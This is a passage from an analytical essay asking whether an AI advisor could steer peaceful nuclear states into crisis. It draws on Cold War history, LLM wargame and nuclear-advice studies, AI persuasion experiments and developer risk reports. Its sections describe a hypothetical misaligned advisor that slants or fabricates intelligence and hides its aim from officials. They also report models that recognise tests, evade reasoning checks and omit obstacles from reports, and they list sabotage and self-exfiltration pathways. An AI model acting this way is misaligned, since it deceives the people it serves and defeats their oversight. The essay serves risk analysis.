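Miles's own evidence has gaps. The KGB's archives are mostly closed, Soviet officials did not tell their allies everything, and retired officers may not want to admit that they panicked. The sources also disagree about when the Soviet alert ended. Miles writes that it ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached its nuclear stage, when people who feared a real attack would have stayed on alert. The board's evidence indicates that the suspension of flights lasted until 10 November and that the alert had ended by 11 November. If the board is right, this part of Miles's argument is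 much weaker.

The board has good evidence that some Soviet forces took unusual steps, while Miles has better evidence about what Soviet leaders believed. Both can be right, because commanders can raise readiness as a precaution without the Politburo expecting war. Whether there was a crisis depends on what the highest decision-makers believed, so Able Archer probably was not one, although evidence from archives that are still closed could change that judgement.

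The Soviet alert could have become more dangerous if the United States had responded in kind. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw the alert and decided that American forces should not raise theirs. The board praised his decision but called it instinctive, because nobody had told him what the Soviet behaviour might mean. Few people in Washington could have overruled him, since the suspension of Soviet flights took a week to appear in Defense Intelligence Agency reports. The United States therefore avoided escalating partly through good judgement and partly because American officials had not noticed what was happening.

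When Reagan learned of Soviet fears, he became more interested in reassuring Soviet leaders. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the United States ought to tell them that nobody intended to attack. In 1984, after the CIA's director sent him a memo on signs of Soviet alarm, Reagan called the events "really scary". American intelligence agencies, however, stated that year that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought this conclusion far too confident, but Miles considers it broadly correct.

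### Did any of these cases start from calm?

None of these false reports was enough to produce a nuclear crisis by itself. The Soviet warning of May 1967 came nearest to doing so. It helped cause a war, but only after months of fighting on the Syrian border, and Egypt's president had his own reasons to act. Pakistan and Israel came closest to having calm relations, and the false report between them led only to a threatening message. All the other cases began with a rivalry or an unresolved quarrel.

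Hewitt and Wilkenfeld counted a larger set of 109 one-sided crises. None arose from pure invention, although leaders may often have misunderstood what their adversary meant.

The cases give more support to the idea that an advisor could worsen a rivalry. In 1967 Egypt trusted the Soviet Union, its main arms supplier, and kept acting on a false Soviet warning after its own general had contradicted it. RYaN shows that reports can become slanted without a plot or a fabricated document, because leaders ask only for signs of danger. An AI advisor that helped decide which signs to look for could have a similar effect. But such reports may achieve little, since many of the professionals who worked with RYaN's reports did not take them seriously.

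These four cases are a biased sample, because people remember cases in which something dramatic happened, or seemed to. Officials must have ignored a great many hoaxes and mistaken reports that historians never recorded, so famous cases make false information look more powerful than it usually is. The Soviet warnings to Egypt are a rare example in which the failures are also on record, and only one of the three warnings led to war. The sample is also biased in the opposite direction, because histories would describe an undiscovered deception as an ordinary dispute.

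The absence of a crisis that began from calm doesn't prove that one is impossible, either. Only the Pakistani case comes close to testing the possibility. If half of all false reports between states on calm terms led to a crisis, a single case would still have an even chance of ending harmlessly. The real proportion is probably far lower, given how many false stories circulate about friendly countries, but nobody has counted them. With so few cases, each one also matters a great deal. Miles writes that scholars know of so few nuclear close calls in general that a new interpretation of one can change how they see the rest.

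## Do AI models escalate when there is no conflict to begin with?

None of those historical cases involved an AI, so they can't show whether one would lean towards confrontation in peacetime. Researchers have tried to find out by putting language models, the systems behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. The most striking results are about how often the models used nuclear weapons. But in most of these experiments the countries were already in conflict when the game began, so the results are limited evidence of how a model would act in peacetime.

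### A game with no opening conflict

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest exception. Eight copies of the same language model each controlled a country in a game lasting 14 simulated days. Every day, each copy could send unlimited messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. A separate model then summarised the consequences for everyone.

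The game had three possible starting points. In the first, one country had already invaded another. In the second, a country had carried out a cyberattack. In the third, which the researchers called neutral, nothing had happened.

The researchers measured escalation by sorting the actions by severity and calculating a score from them. Most of the five models escalated during the 14 days, even from the neutral start. Across the study, models tended to get into arms races, and all of them sometimes escalated suddenly, in ways the researchers found hard to predict. In rare cases, a model used nuclear weapons. Some of the models' explanations relied on deterrence or the advantages of striking first.

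This is good evidence that a language model can escalate without a conflict to react to. But the neutral scenario was closer to a standing rivalry than to the peace between Britain and France. The researchers based the eight countries on simplified versions of real ones. They wrote some as wanting to change the world order and others as wanting to keep it, so some had conflicting goals from the first day.

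A score can also rise without a crisis. Two countries can build up their forces for two weeks without the leaders of either believing they must respond to a threat within days. In the chain from calm to crisis, an arms race belongs roughly where leaders start acting on their suspicions, which is still several steps before a crisis.

The models in this study date from 2023 and include GPT-4, Claude 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Rivera and colleagues reported the results for that last version separately because it did not represent the products people use. They also warned that the wording of their prompts had probably affected the results.

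Some of the escalation may come from the format. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Emery found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Emery suggested this was because computer models leave out the non-material costs of war.

### Replaying old wars

A few months earlier, *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used language models to replay the First World War, the Second World War and China's Warring States period. Each model played a country, with a profile covering its leadership, armed forces, resources, history, policies and public morale. The researchers wanted to know whether some triggers mattered more than others, and whether different conditions could have prevented the wars.

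Varying the trigger while keeping the background fixed is a sensible way to approach the peacetime question. A false report can imitate a trigger far more easily than it can imitate decades of hostility, so it would help to know how much the trigger contributes to escalation.

Historical simulations are a poor way to test whether language models escalate when there is no existing conflict. The models almost certainly learned from their training data how 1914 turned out, so a simulated war could reflect memory more than judgement about causes. Europe in 1914 also had opposing alliances and detailed war plans, so even a replay without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand would begin from a rivalry.

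### Twenty-one games that begin in a crisis

Newer models have played more elaborate games, but these games start much closer to war. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, including one for each model against a copy of itself.

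On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers, up to 1,000, that Payne used to rank them.

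All seven scenarios opened in a crisis. In one, allies were threatening to defect if the leader backed down. In another, intelligence reported that the opponent might launch a nuclear attack within hours. The games therefore show how models behave in a confrontation they did not create.

The results are easy to misquote, because Payne counts four different levels of nuclear action and each includes everything above it:

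| Highest level reached | All games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use", starting with a strike on a military target | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat, such as a threat to destroy cities | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | Three times | 0% | 7% | 14% |

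The share of games in which a player fired a nuclear weapon may be a little lower than 95 per cent. Threats to destroy cities rank above tactical strikes on the ladder, so a game could count as "tactical use" because of a threat alone. Payne mentions three occasions on which a player made such a threat when nobody had used a nuclear weapon.

Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in only one of the three cases where it occurred. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning and a series of tactical strikes. The game included random accidents that could make an action more severe than the player intended, and these turned both choices into all-out war.

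Rates per game also make nuclear use sound more frequent than it was, because the games lasted almost 16 turns on average. As an illustration, a player with a 5 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on any one turn would use at least one in 56 per cent of 16-turn games. With two such players, at least one of them would do so in 81 per cent of games.

A bigger problem is that the rules rewarded escalation. After each turn, territory moved towards whichever side had chosen the more severe action, and a large enough lead won the game. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their mildest choice, made 6.9 per cent of the time, was to return their forces to their starting positions. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they treated any concession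 as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring seems at least as good an explanation, since a concession would have given away territory in a contest that only one side could win. The game had no way to score a compromise like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

### What deadlines did to GPT-5.2

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups:

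| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) | 900 (between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning) |
| Average level of all its actions | 78 | 200 |
| Reached the "tactical use" level | 17% | 100% |
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The other two models barely changed. Claude's average action rose from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180, so the finding applies to one model rather than to language models in general.

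Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. Some of those scenarios strongly encouraged nuclear use. The prompt about an imminent first strike, for example, included the statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action". A model that escalates after reading this may simply be following the prompt.

The best evidence for a real deadline effect comes from a less dramatic scenario where two states competed for rare earth deposits. Mining permits expired after 15 turns, and the state holding more territory at that point would win the whole concession. The prompt described no threat to either state's survival, yet GPT-5.2 reached at least the level of a tactical nuclear strike in both of its games. On the last turn of one game, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain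 strategic defeat", then ordered a limited strike and won.

Payne also reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even in the first-strike scenario. His list of open-ended games does not include that scenario, so these rounds were apparently separate from the 21 games.

If the deadline effect is real, it is partly reassuring about peacetime. Leaders in calm times rarely face a deadline after which they lose everything, so the open-ended games are the better guide. GPT-5.2 was almost too restrained in those games. In one, two copies of it played all 40 turns of an alliance crisis without going beyond nuclear signalling.

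Worryingly, a government could test such a model in quiet conditions, find it cautious, and learn little about how it behaves under a deadline. Payne draws the same lesson about safety testing. The belief that time to respond is limited is also part of what defines a crisis. A false report that convinced officials they had only days to act might therefore change both their own judgement and the advice they got from an honest AI system. Peacetime also has some deadlines, such as the expiry of a treaty or, in Payne's scenario, a mining permit.

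Games between identical models may indicate what would happen if rival governments used similar advisors. Claude's game against itself ended after seven turns and Gemini's after nine, while GPT-5.2's ran to the turn limit. This is consistent with the idea that two similar advisors could share a tendency toward either restraint or aggression. But each model played only one such game, and the scenarios differed.

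### Asking models for advice

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models as advisors rather than leaders, which is closer to the job an AI advisor would do. The researchers told eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Chinese systems, to recommend one option from a fixed list for each nuclear decision. Experts in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios. The researchers varied the country receiving the advice and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

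| Decision | Scenarios | Example | Recommendations (lowest to highest model) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How far to escalate | 76 | An enemy has destroyed half of the state's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes | No escalation: 32–58%. Nuclear threat: 8–22%. Nuclear use: 0–2% |
| Whether to accept arms control | 25 | A treaty would ban nuclear tests | Refuse: 41–72% |
| How to respond to another state's nuclear programme | 25 | An unstable regime has acquired materials for a bomb | A middle level of intervention, such as covert sabotage: 51–67% |
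| Whether to seek nuclear weapons | 25 | A state without them faces several threatening neighbours | Do not seek them: 99–100% |

The escalation scenarios all involve a crisis or conflict, so the figures for nuclear threats don't describe peacetime advice. The other three groups include decisions governments also face in peacetime. In those groups, the models almost never recommended building a bomb, but usually recommended some intervention against another state that might be building one.

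That last result may matter most for peacetime. Sabotaging another country's nuclear programme is a hostile act, and if the target found out, a quiet rivalry could quickly become a crisis. However, the result is weak evidence that AI is especially aggressive. The scenario in the example describes a serious danger, human advisors have faced similar choices, and Jensen and colleagues did not ask any humans the same questions. The fixed lists also left out reasonable answers. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the arms control questions, the models chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

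Both studies tested GPT-5.2. As a leader in Payne's game, it reached the "tactical use" level in 64 per cent of its appearances. As an advisor, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 answers to the escalation questions, and a nuclear threat in 15 per cent. The two rates of nuclear use are not directly comparable, because Payne's covers whole games and the other covers single answers, but a gap that large suggests that the role and the rules matter at least as much as the model.

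The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers and something milder in others. An official who asked only once could not tell whether the model would give the same advice again.

Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of escalation answers when advising North Korea, but in only 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may be appropriate, because nuclear states have different doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike clearly raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

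In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Payne ran all his simulations in English, as did Jensen and colleagues.

The benchmark's scenarios also leave out present-day alliances, so that the researchers could put different countries into the same situation. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model would be slower to recommend force against an ally than against a rival.

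### Recommending action and reporting a threat

All these experiments test what a model does or recommends after someone has described the situation to it. In peacetime, an AI advisor would have more influence over that description. Its users would want to know whether another state was preparing for war, and a false or slanted answer would be the danger. None of the studies above tested this directly by giving a model several weeks of ordinary intelligence about two states at peace and counting how often its summary reported a threat.

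Payne's first-strike scenario hints at what such a test might find. Claude questioned the warning because confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and acting on a mistake could cause the war it was meant to prevent. It began by returning its forces to their starting positions, though it later escalated and won. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, launched an all-out nuclear attack by the fourth turn, partly because its opponent had issued several final warnings. If this difference holds up, a government's choice of model could affect how easily a bad report spreads.

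A tendency to escalate is also different from a hidden aim, so a bad score on a benchmark would not prove that a model is misaligned. The models in Payne's games deceived each other. When Claude took more serious steps, it went further than it had announced 60 to 70 per cent of the time. But the models were deceiving opponents in a contest, and they explained their plans in private notes that Payne could read. A misaligned advisor would have to deceive the people it worked for. It might also give moderate answers whenever it suspected a test, so a good score would not rule out misalignment.

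A simple bias could still do harm through a slow build-up of alarming assessments. Researchers could measure such a bias much more easily than find a hidden aim, at least if they tested the system officials use. Jensen and colleagues point out that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version they tested.

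## Can an AI system change officials' judgement and keep a hidden aim for months?

To create a crisis, an AI advisor would have to make officials believe its alarming assessments and keep its aim hidden while the crisis developed. A system could have either ability without the other. It might change someone's mind in 15 minutes but be unable to carry out a month-long plan, or it might slant its advice the same way every day for a year without convincing anyone.

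### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on influence comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Several of them work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI systems. The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

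In three of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

Compared with that control group, leading AI models moved people by about 13 points. No group of humans did as well:

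| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best performers in an online persuasion contest (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching (43) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

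The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and participants' feeling that the persuader had made things up was only 0.05.

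An official who questions an advisor at length would be in much the same position as these participants. But a one-page daily summary is closer to the restricted version, which had no advantage over a good human.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for years. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and behaviour, and found sizeable effects on political behaviour. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that the effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. An advisor that made a minister more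 suspicious of another state would therefore not necessarily make the minister more willing to move troops.

### How long the change lasts

Most of the effect fades. In an earlier British experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's immediate effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their own participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 rated the statements again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered people a new £1 about four and a half months later.

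About 14 per cent of the effect was left after ten months. If people had lost 60 per cent of the remaining effect every month, only about 0.01 per cent would have been left. Most of the change seems to fade quickly while a small part lasts, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models.

One conversation would therefore contribute little to a crisis that took half a year to build. But officials might consult an advisor every day. Ten conversations could leave a lasting change of anywhere from 1.9 points, the same as one conversation, if each only refreshed the same opinion, to 19 points if their effects added up in full. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a question for future research.

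Governments also write their opinions down. An analyst who was alarmed in January may have calmed down by April, but the January assessment will still be on file, and colleagues may be citing it.

### From a stranger to a government

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI can change the judgement of serving officials, intelligence analysts or foreign-policy experts. Research on AI advice to politicians mostly tests the AI. For example, *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares models' reasoning with the explanations that accompany Romanian bills. This comparison doesn't show whether a legislator would take a model's advice.

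The 13 points measure a change in how participants rated policies, which does not imply an equal rise in the probability that a government assigns to an attack. Opinions about policy depend partly on values, but whether another state is moving its missiles is a question of fact, and a colleague with a satellite photograph may be able to answer it the next morning. Nobody in the experiments argued the other side. In a government, the ambassador and the rival intelligence agency would, and they might have known the minister for years. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI that is more persuasive than strangers might not be more persuasive than people its audience already knows and trusts.

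An assessment also usually needs several people's agreement. Among participants who began by opposing a statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. Suppose, generously, that an AI had the same chance with each of five sceptical officials, and that they made up their minds independently. It would have a 46 per cent chance of winning over at least three of them, but only a 2.5 per cent chance of winning over all five. An agency that lets one dissenter hold up a warning is therefore much harder to mislead than one that goes with the majority. (Real officials talk to each other, so one firm sceptic could change several minds back, or one convert could bring the others along.)

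Expertise should also help officials resist persuasion, although the experiments give only weak support for this. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7 points among those who knew less. But participants who knew a fair amount about British policy had much less expertise than an official who has studied the Chinese navy for 20 years.

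Officials ask for the advisor's help, so they are not on guard as they might be with a lobbyist. The advisor may not need to win an argument. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) asked people whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five, and found that ChatGPT's advice affected their answers even when it came without an argument. An advisor may also earn trust in one field and use it in another. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) predicts that if models are right more often about tactical and operational matters, their recommendations will carry more weight elsewhere in national security.

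Suspicion of the supplier might not protect a government much. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 American adults debated the same AI model, introduced as either an American or a Chinese chatbot. Before the debate, people had less of one kind of trust in the "Chinese" chatbot, the kind they might have in a person, but it changed their minds just as much as the "American" one. This would matter most for a smaller nuclear state that bought its advisor abroad. Training may help more than labelling an AI's origin, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a brief lesson about AI gave some protection.

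I think AI is persuasive enough to matter in an office where few people check it, but nobody has shown that it can overcome organised disagreement.

### A plan or a slant

To create a crisis, an advisor would have to keep pushing in the same direction, because influencing one assessment would not be enough. It could do this by following a plan or merely by having a consistent bias.

To carry out a plan over months, the advisor would need to remember what it had told different officials, adjust when events went the wrong way, and sometimes hold back for a later opportunity. If separate copies served the foreign ministry and the defence ministry, they would need to coordinate. All this requires memory and communication, which leave records that somebody could read. AI agents coordinated without permission in some of the incidents of 2026, but only over days.

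A slant requires none of this, because copies of a model share the same trained parameters. If one copy tends to read ambiguous military news as threatening, the others will too. A copy that summarises a speech in January and another that assesses an exercise in June will both lean towards the threatening reading, even though neither has a record of the other. The 73 slightly alarming assessments in the earlier example might come from 73 unconnected conversations.

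A hidden aim could work in the same way. If training had left a model with an aim that a confrontation would serve, each copy could work out separately which answer would help, much as supporters of a political party vote the same way without consulting each other. From the outside, this would be hard to tell apart from a simple bias, though the two might respond differently to correction. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* found that simple changes by users made a model's advice less escalatory, as one would hope if the cause were a bias. A model with a hidden aim might comply only where it expected somebody to check.

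The same paper describes models' answers on national security as highly variable, and Jensen and colleagues found that five answers to the same question often disagreed. This is some evidence against a rigid slant, but not against a weak one, because answers can vary widely and still lean one way on average.

A slant works much better for interpreting events than for inventing them. If one copy invented a convoy of missile launchers, a second copy would have no record of it and would give a different story to an official who asked for details. A slant therefore needs suitable real events, which are common between rivals but rare between Britain and France. An advisor trying to set those two countries against each other would probably need to fabricate evidence and keep the story consistent, which would require a plan.

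### How long a task can AI systems complete?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how much AI can do without help. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which the model should succeed half the time. In May 2026 METR put this horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

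That figure is uncertain. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR calls measurements above that level unreliable. In a post that March, METR (2026) also noted that most reasonable alternatives to its statistical methods would lower its recent estimates for 50 per cent success, although they would often raise those for 80 per cent success.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing a report in *The Information*, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

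Even a week is much shorter than the time a crisis takes to build. The 1967 war began about three weeks after the Soviet warning to Egypt, the fictional U3 needed about four months, and the Soviet search for signs of an attack lasted years. If the doubling continued, the horizon would grow from a working week to four months of work in about 15 months.

But the comparison is loose, and it can understate the risk. A time horizon measures the amount of work in a task, not how long the AI stays active, so a four-month deception might need very little work. If the advisor had to write one misleading paragraph every working day, and each would take a human expert 15 minutes, the total would be about 21 hours. The hard part would be keeping the paragraphs consistent with each other and with events over the four months, which METR's tests do not measure.

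The tasks are also very different from misleading a government. Most of the tasks behind the 16-hour figure involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and nobody is trying to stop the AI. A failed attempt at a programming task has no consequences, but a failed deception might expose the advisor, so success half the time would not be enough for a plan with many steps.

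Models do worse when the work needs judgement. In one task in METR's update, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

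OpenAI's own records are consistent with this. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's figures, OpenAI's agents complete 35 per cent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data of this kind that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He may well be right about the current level of ability, but the rise since March is more worrying.

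All this evidence is about plans, so it puts hardly any limit on how long a system could keep slanting its answers. METR explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. Writing a slightly gloomy summary every day for a year is likewise a short task repeated, and models have been able to write summaries for years. The good reasons to doubt that AI could follow a secret plan for six months therefore don't apply to a system that gives the same kind of answer every time somebody asks.

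### What developers have reported

Developers have taken the risk of AI steering human decisions seriously since at least 2024. In October of that year, Anthropic published sabotage evaluations, including one that tested whether a model could lead people to a wrong business decision without making them suspicious. The company concluded that simple safeguards were enough for its models at the time, but that stronger ones would probably be needed soon. Those models were much weaker than the ones governments use now, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

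Anthropic (2025), in a pilot risk report, listed "decision sabotage within major governments" as a separate way a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, and the company kept it in its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026), which reviewed the later report, lists it as the last of eight such pathways. The other seven mostly concern AI companies themselves, and include a model sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself out of the company's control.

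Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports the company's overall conclusion that the risk from harmful actions taken largely by the models themselves was low but not negligible. This conclusion covers the pathways together, so it can't serve as an estimate for government decisions alone.

Some of the safeguards work better against a coordinated scheme than against a slant. Anthropic cites limits on how far complex plans can spread, and on the spread of misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. If those limits are real, they make a coordinated scheme less likely, and also a slant that appears only when the subject is, say, China. A general tendency towards pessimism would not need to spread in this way, although Anthropic would be more likely to notice it in everyday use.

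Monitoring has a more obvious gap. The 2025 report lists several checks on how Anthropic's own staff use the models, including code review. Those checks would not cover an advisor on a classified government network, so its users would have to monitor it. Anthropic does consider such systems, and a longer Anthropic risk report includes a separate alignment assessment of Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

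These are companies' assessments of their own products. The commentator Zvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* of being sceptical about the assessments at first but coming to value them, because Anthropic was disclosing alarming things it could have kept to itself.

OpenAI's November 2026 safety documentation, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the company's two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. This evidence is less direct because it concerns ordinary tasks rather than advice to officials, but leaving out inconvenient facts can also slant a summary written for an official.

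The same document reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading checks on its written reasoning. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found a related problem in judgements about war, so a government's own tests could miss an advisor's slant. This could happen without a plan lasting months, because each copy of the advisor would only have to recognise that it was being tested.

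## How long would it take, and would waiting for a crisis be quicker?

An AI advisor that started in peacetime would have to stay in use, and keep its influence, until relations between the countries broke down. The best guide to how long that might take is how long real partners took to become nuclear adversaries.

| States | Starting point | Nuclear danger | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States and Soviet Union | Joint victory over Germany, May 1945 | Berlin blockade, June 1948 | About 3 years |
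| China and Soviet Union | First serious quarrel within their alliance, February 1956 | Border battles and Soviet nuclear threats, March to September 1969 | About 13 years |
| India and Pakistan | Standing rivalry, until an attack in Kashmir on 22 April 2025 | Indian missile strikes, 7 May 2025 | 15 days |

### Two slow breakdowns

The United States and the Soviet Union ended the war in Europe as wary allies. They quarrelled over Poland in 1945 and over Soviet troops in Iran in early 1946. In March 1947 Harry Truman asked Congress for money to help Greece and Turkey resist communism, and a year later communists took power in Czechoslovakia. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had dropped atomic bombs on Japan, but these aircraft were not equipped to carry them. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb until 1949,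 so only the United States could have started a nuclear war.

China and the Soviet Union signed an alliance in 1950. The trouble began in February 1956, when Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin without consulting Mao Zedong. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised to help China build a nuclear bomb, but it withdrew the promise in 1959 and recalled about 1,400 technical specialists in 1960. China tested its own bomb in 1964. Over the next few years the Soviet Union roughly doubled its forces near the Chinese border.

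On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on an island in the Ussuri River, and a larger battle followed two weeks later. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. In October, with the Sino-Soviet alliance treaty still formally in force, many Chinese leaders left Beijing because they feared that the arrival of Soviet negotiators was cover for a nuclear attack.

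Relations took 13 years to deteriorate into the first battle, but the last stage, from that battle to talk of a nuclear strike, took less than six months.

### What took so long

In both cases, leaders had to change their beliefs, and the states also had to acquire something to fight over and put forces where they could fight. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to fewer than 2 million in 1947, which suggests the government did not expect a war. China took eight years after the first quarrel to get a bomb. Each partnership also had supporters. Truman had to persuade a Congress that wanted to cut spending, and Soviet and Chinese officials had careers and factories that depended on cooperation.

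An advisor might speed up the change in beliefs. Delivering the 73 slightly alarming assessments in the earlier example would take about 17 months at one a week. The 121 needed between friendlier states would take about 28 months, and the leader would still have no dispute to fight about and few forces in position. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may shorten response timelines, but that applies to governments reacting to an event. It would not make Congress pass a budget or the army build a new base any faster.

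Nobody was trying to hurry these breakdowns, so an advisor might cause one in less than three years. But the governments also had real conflicts of interest, and an advisor working on Britain and France would have no such conflicts to exploit. A revolution can be quicker. Jimmy Carter called Iran "an island of stability" at the end of 1977, and 22 months later Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. But that required the fall of a government, which would be hard for an advisor to bring about.

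Both slow cases are famous because they ended in nuclear danger, but most partnerships that go through a bad year never reach that point. Three years is therefore a reasonable guess at how long a successful breakdown takes, but it doesn't indicate how likely one is.

### Fifteen days in 2025

The 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan needed none of this preparation. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India suspended a treaty on sharing river water, and both countries soon closed their airspace to each other's airlines. India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries exchanged air, drone and missile attacks until a ceasefire on 10 May.

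Early that day, reports said that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the body that oversees its nuclear weapons. The defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, denied that any meeting had taken place or was planned. (He was the same minister who had answered a fake Israeli nuclear threat in 2016.)

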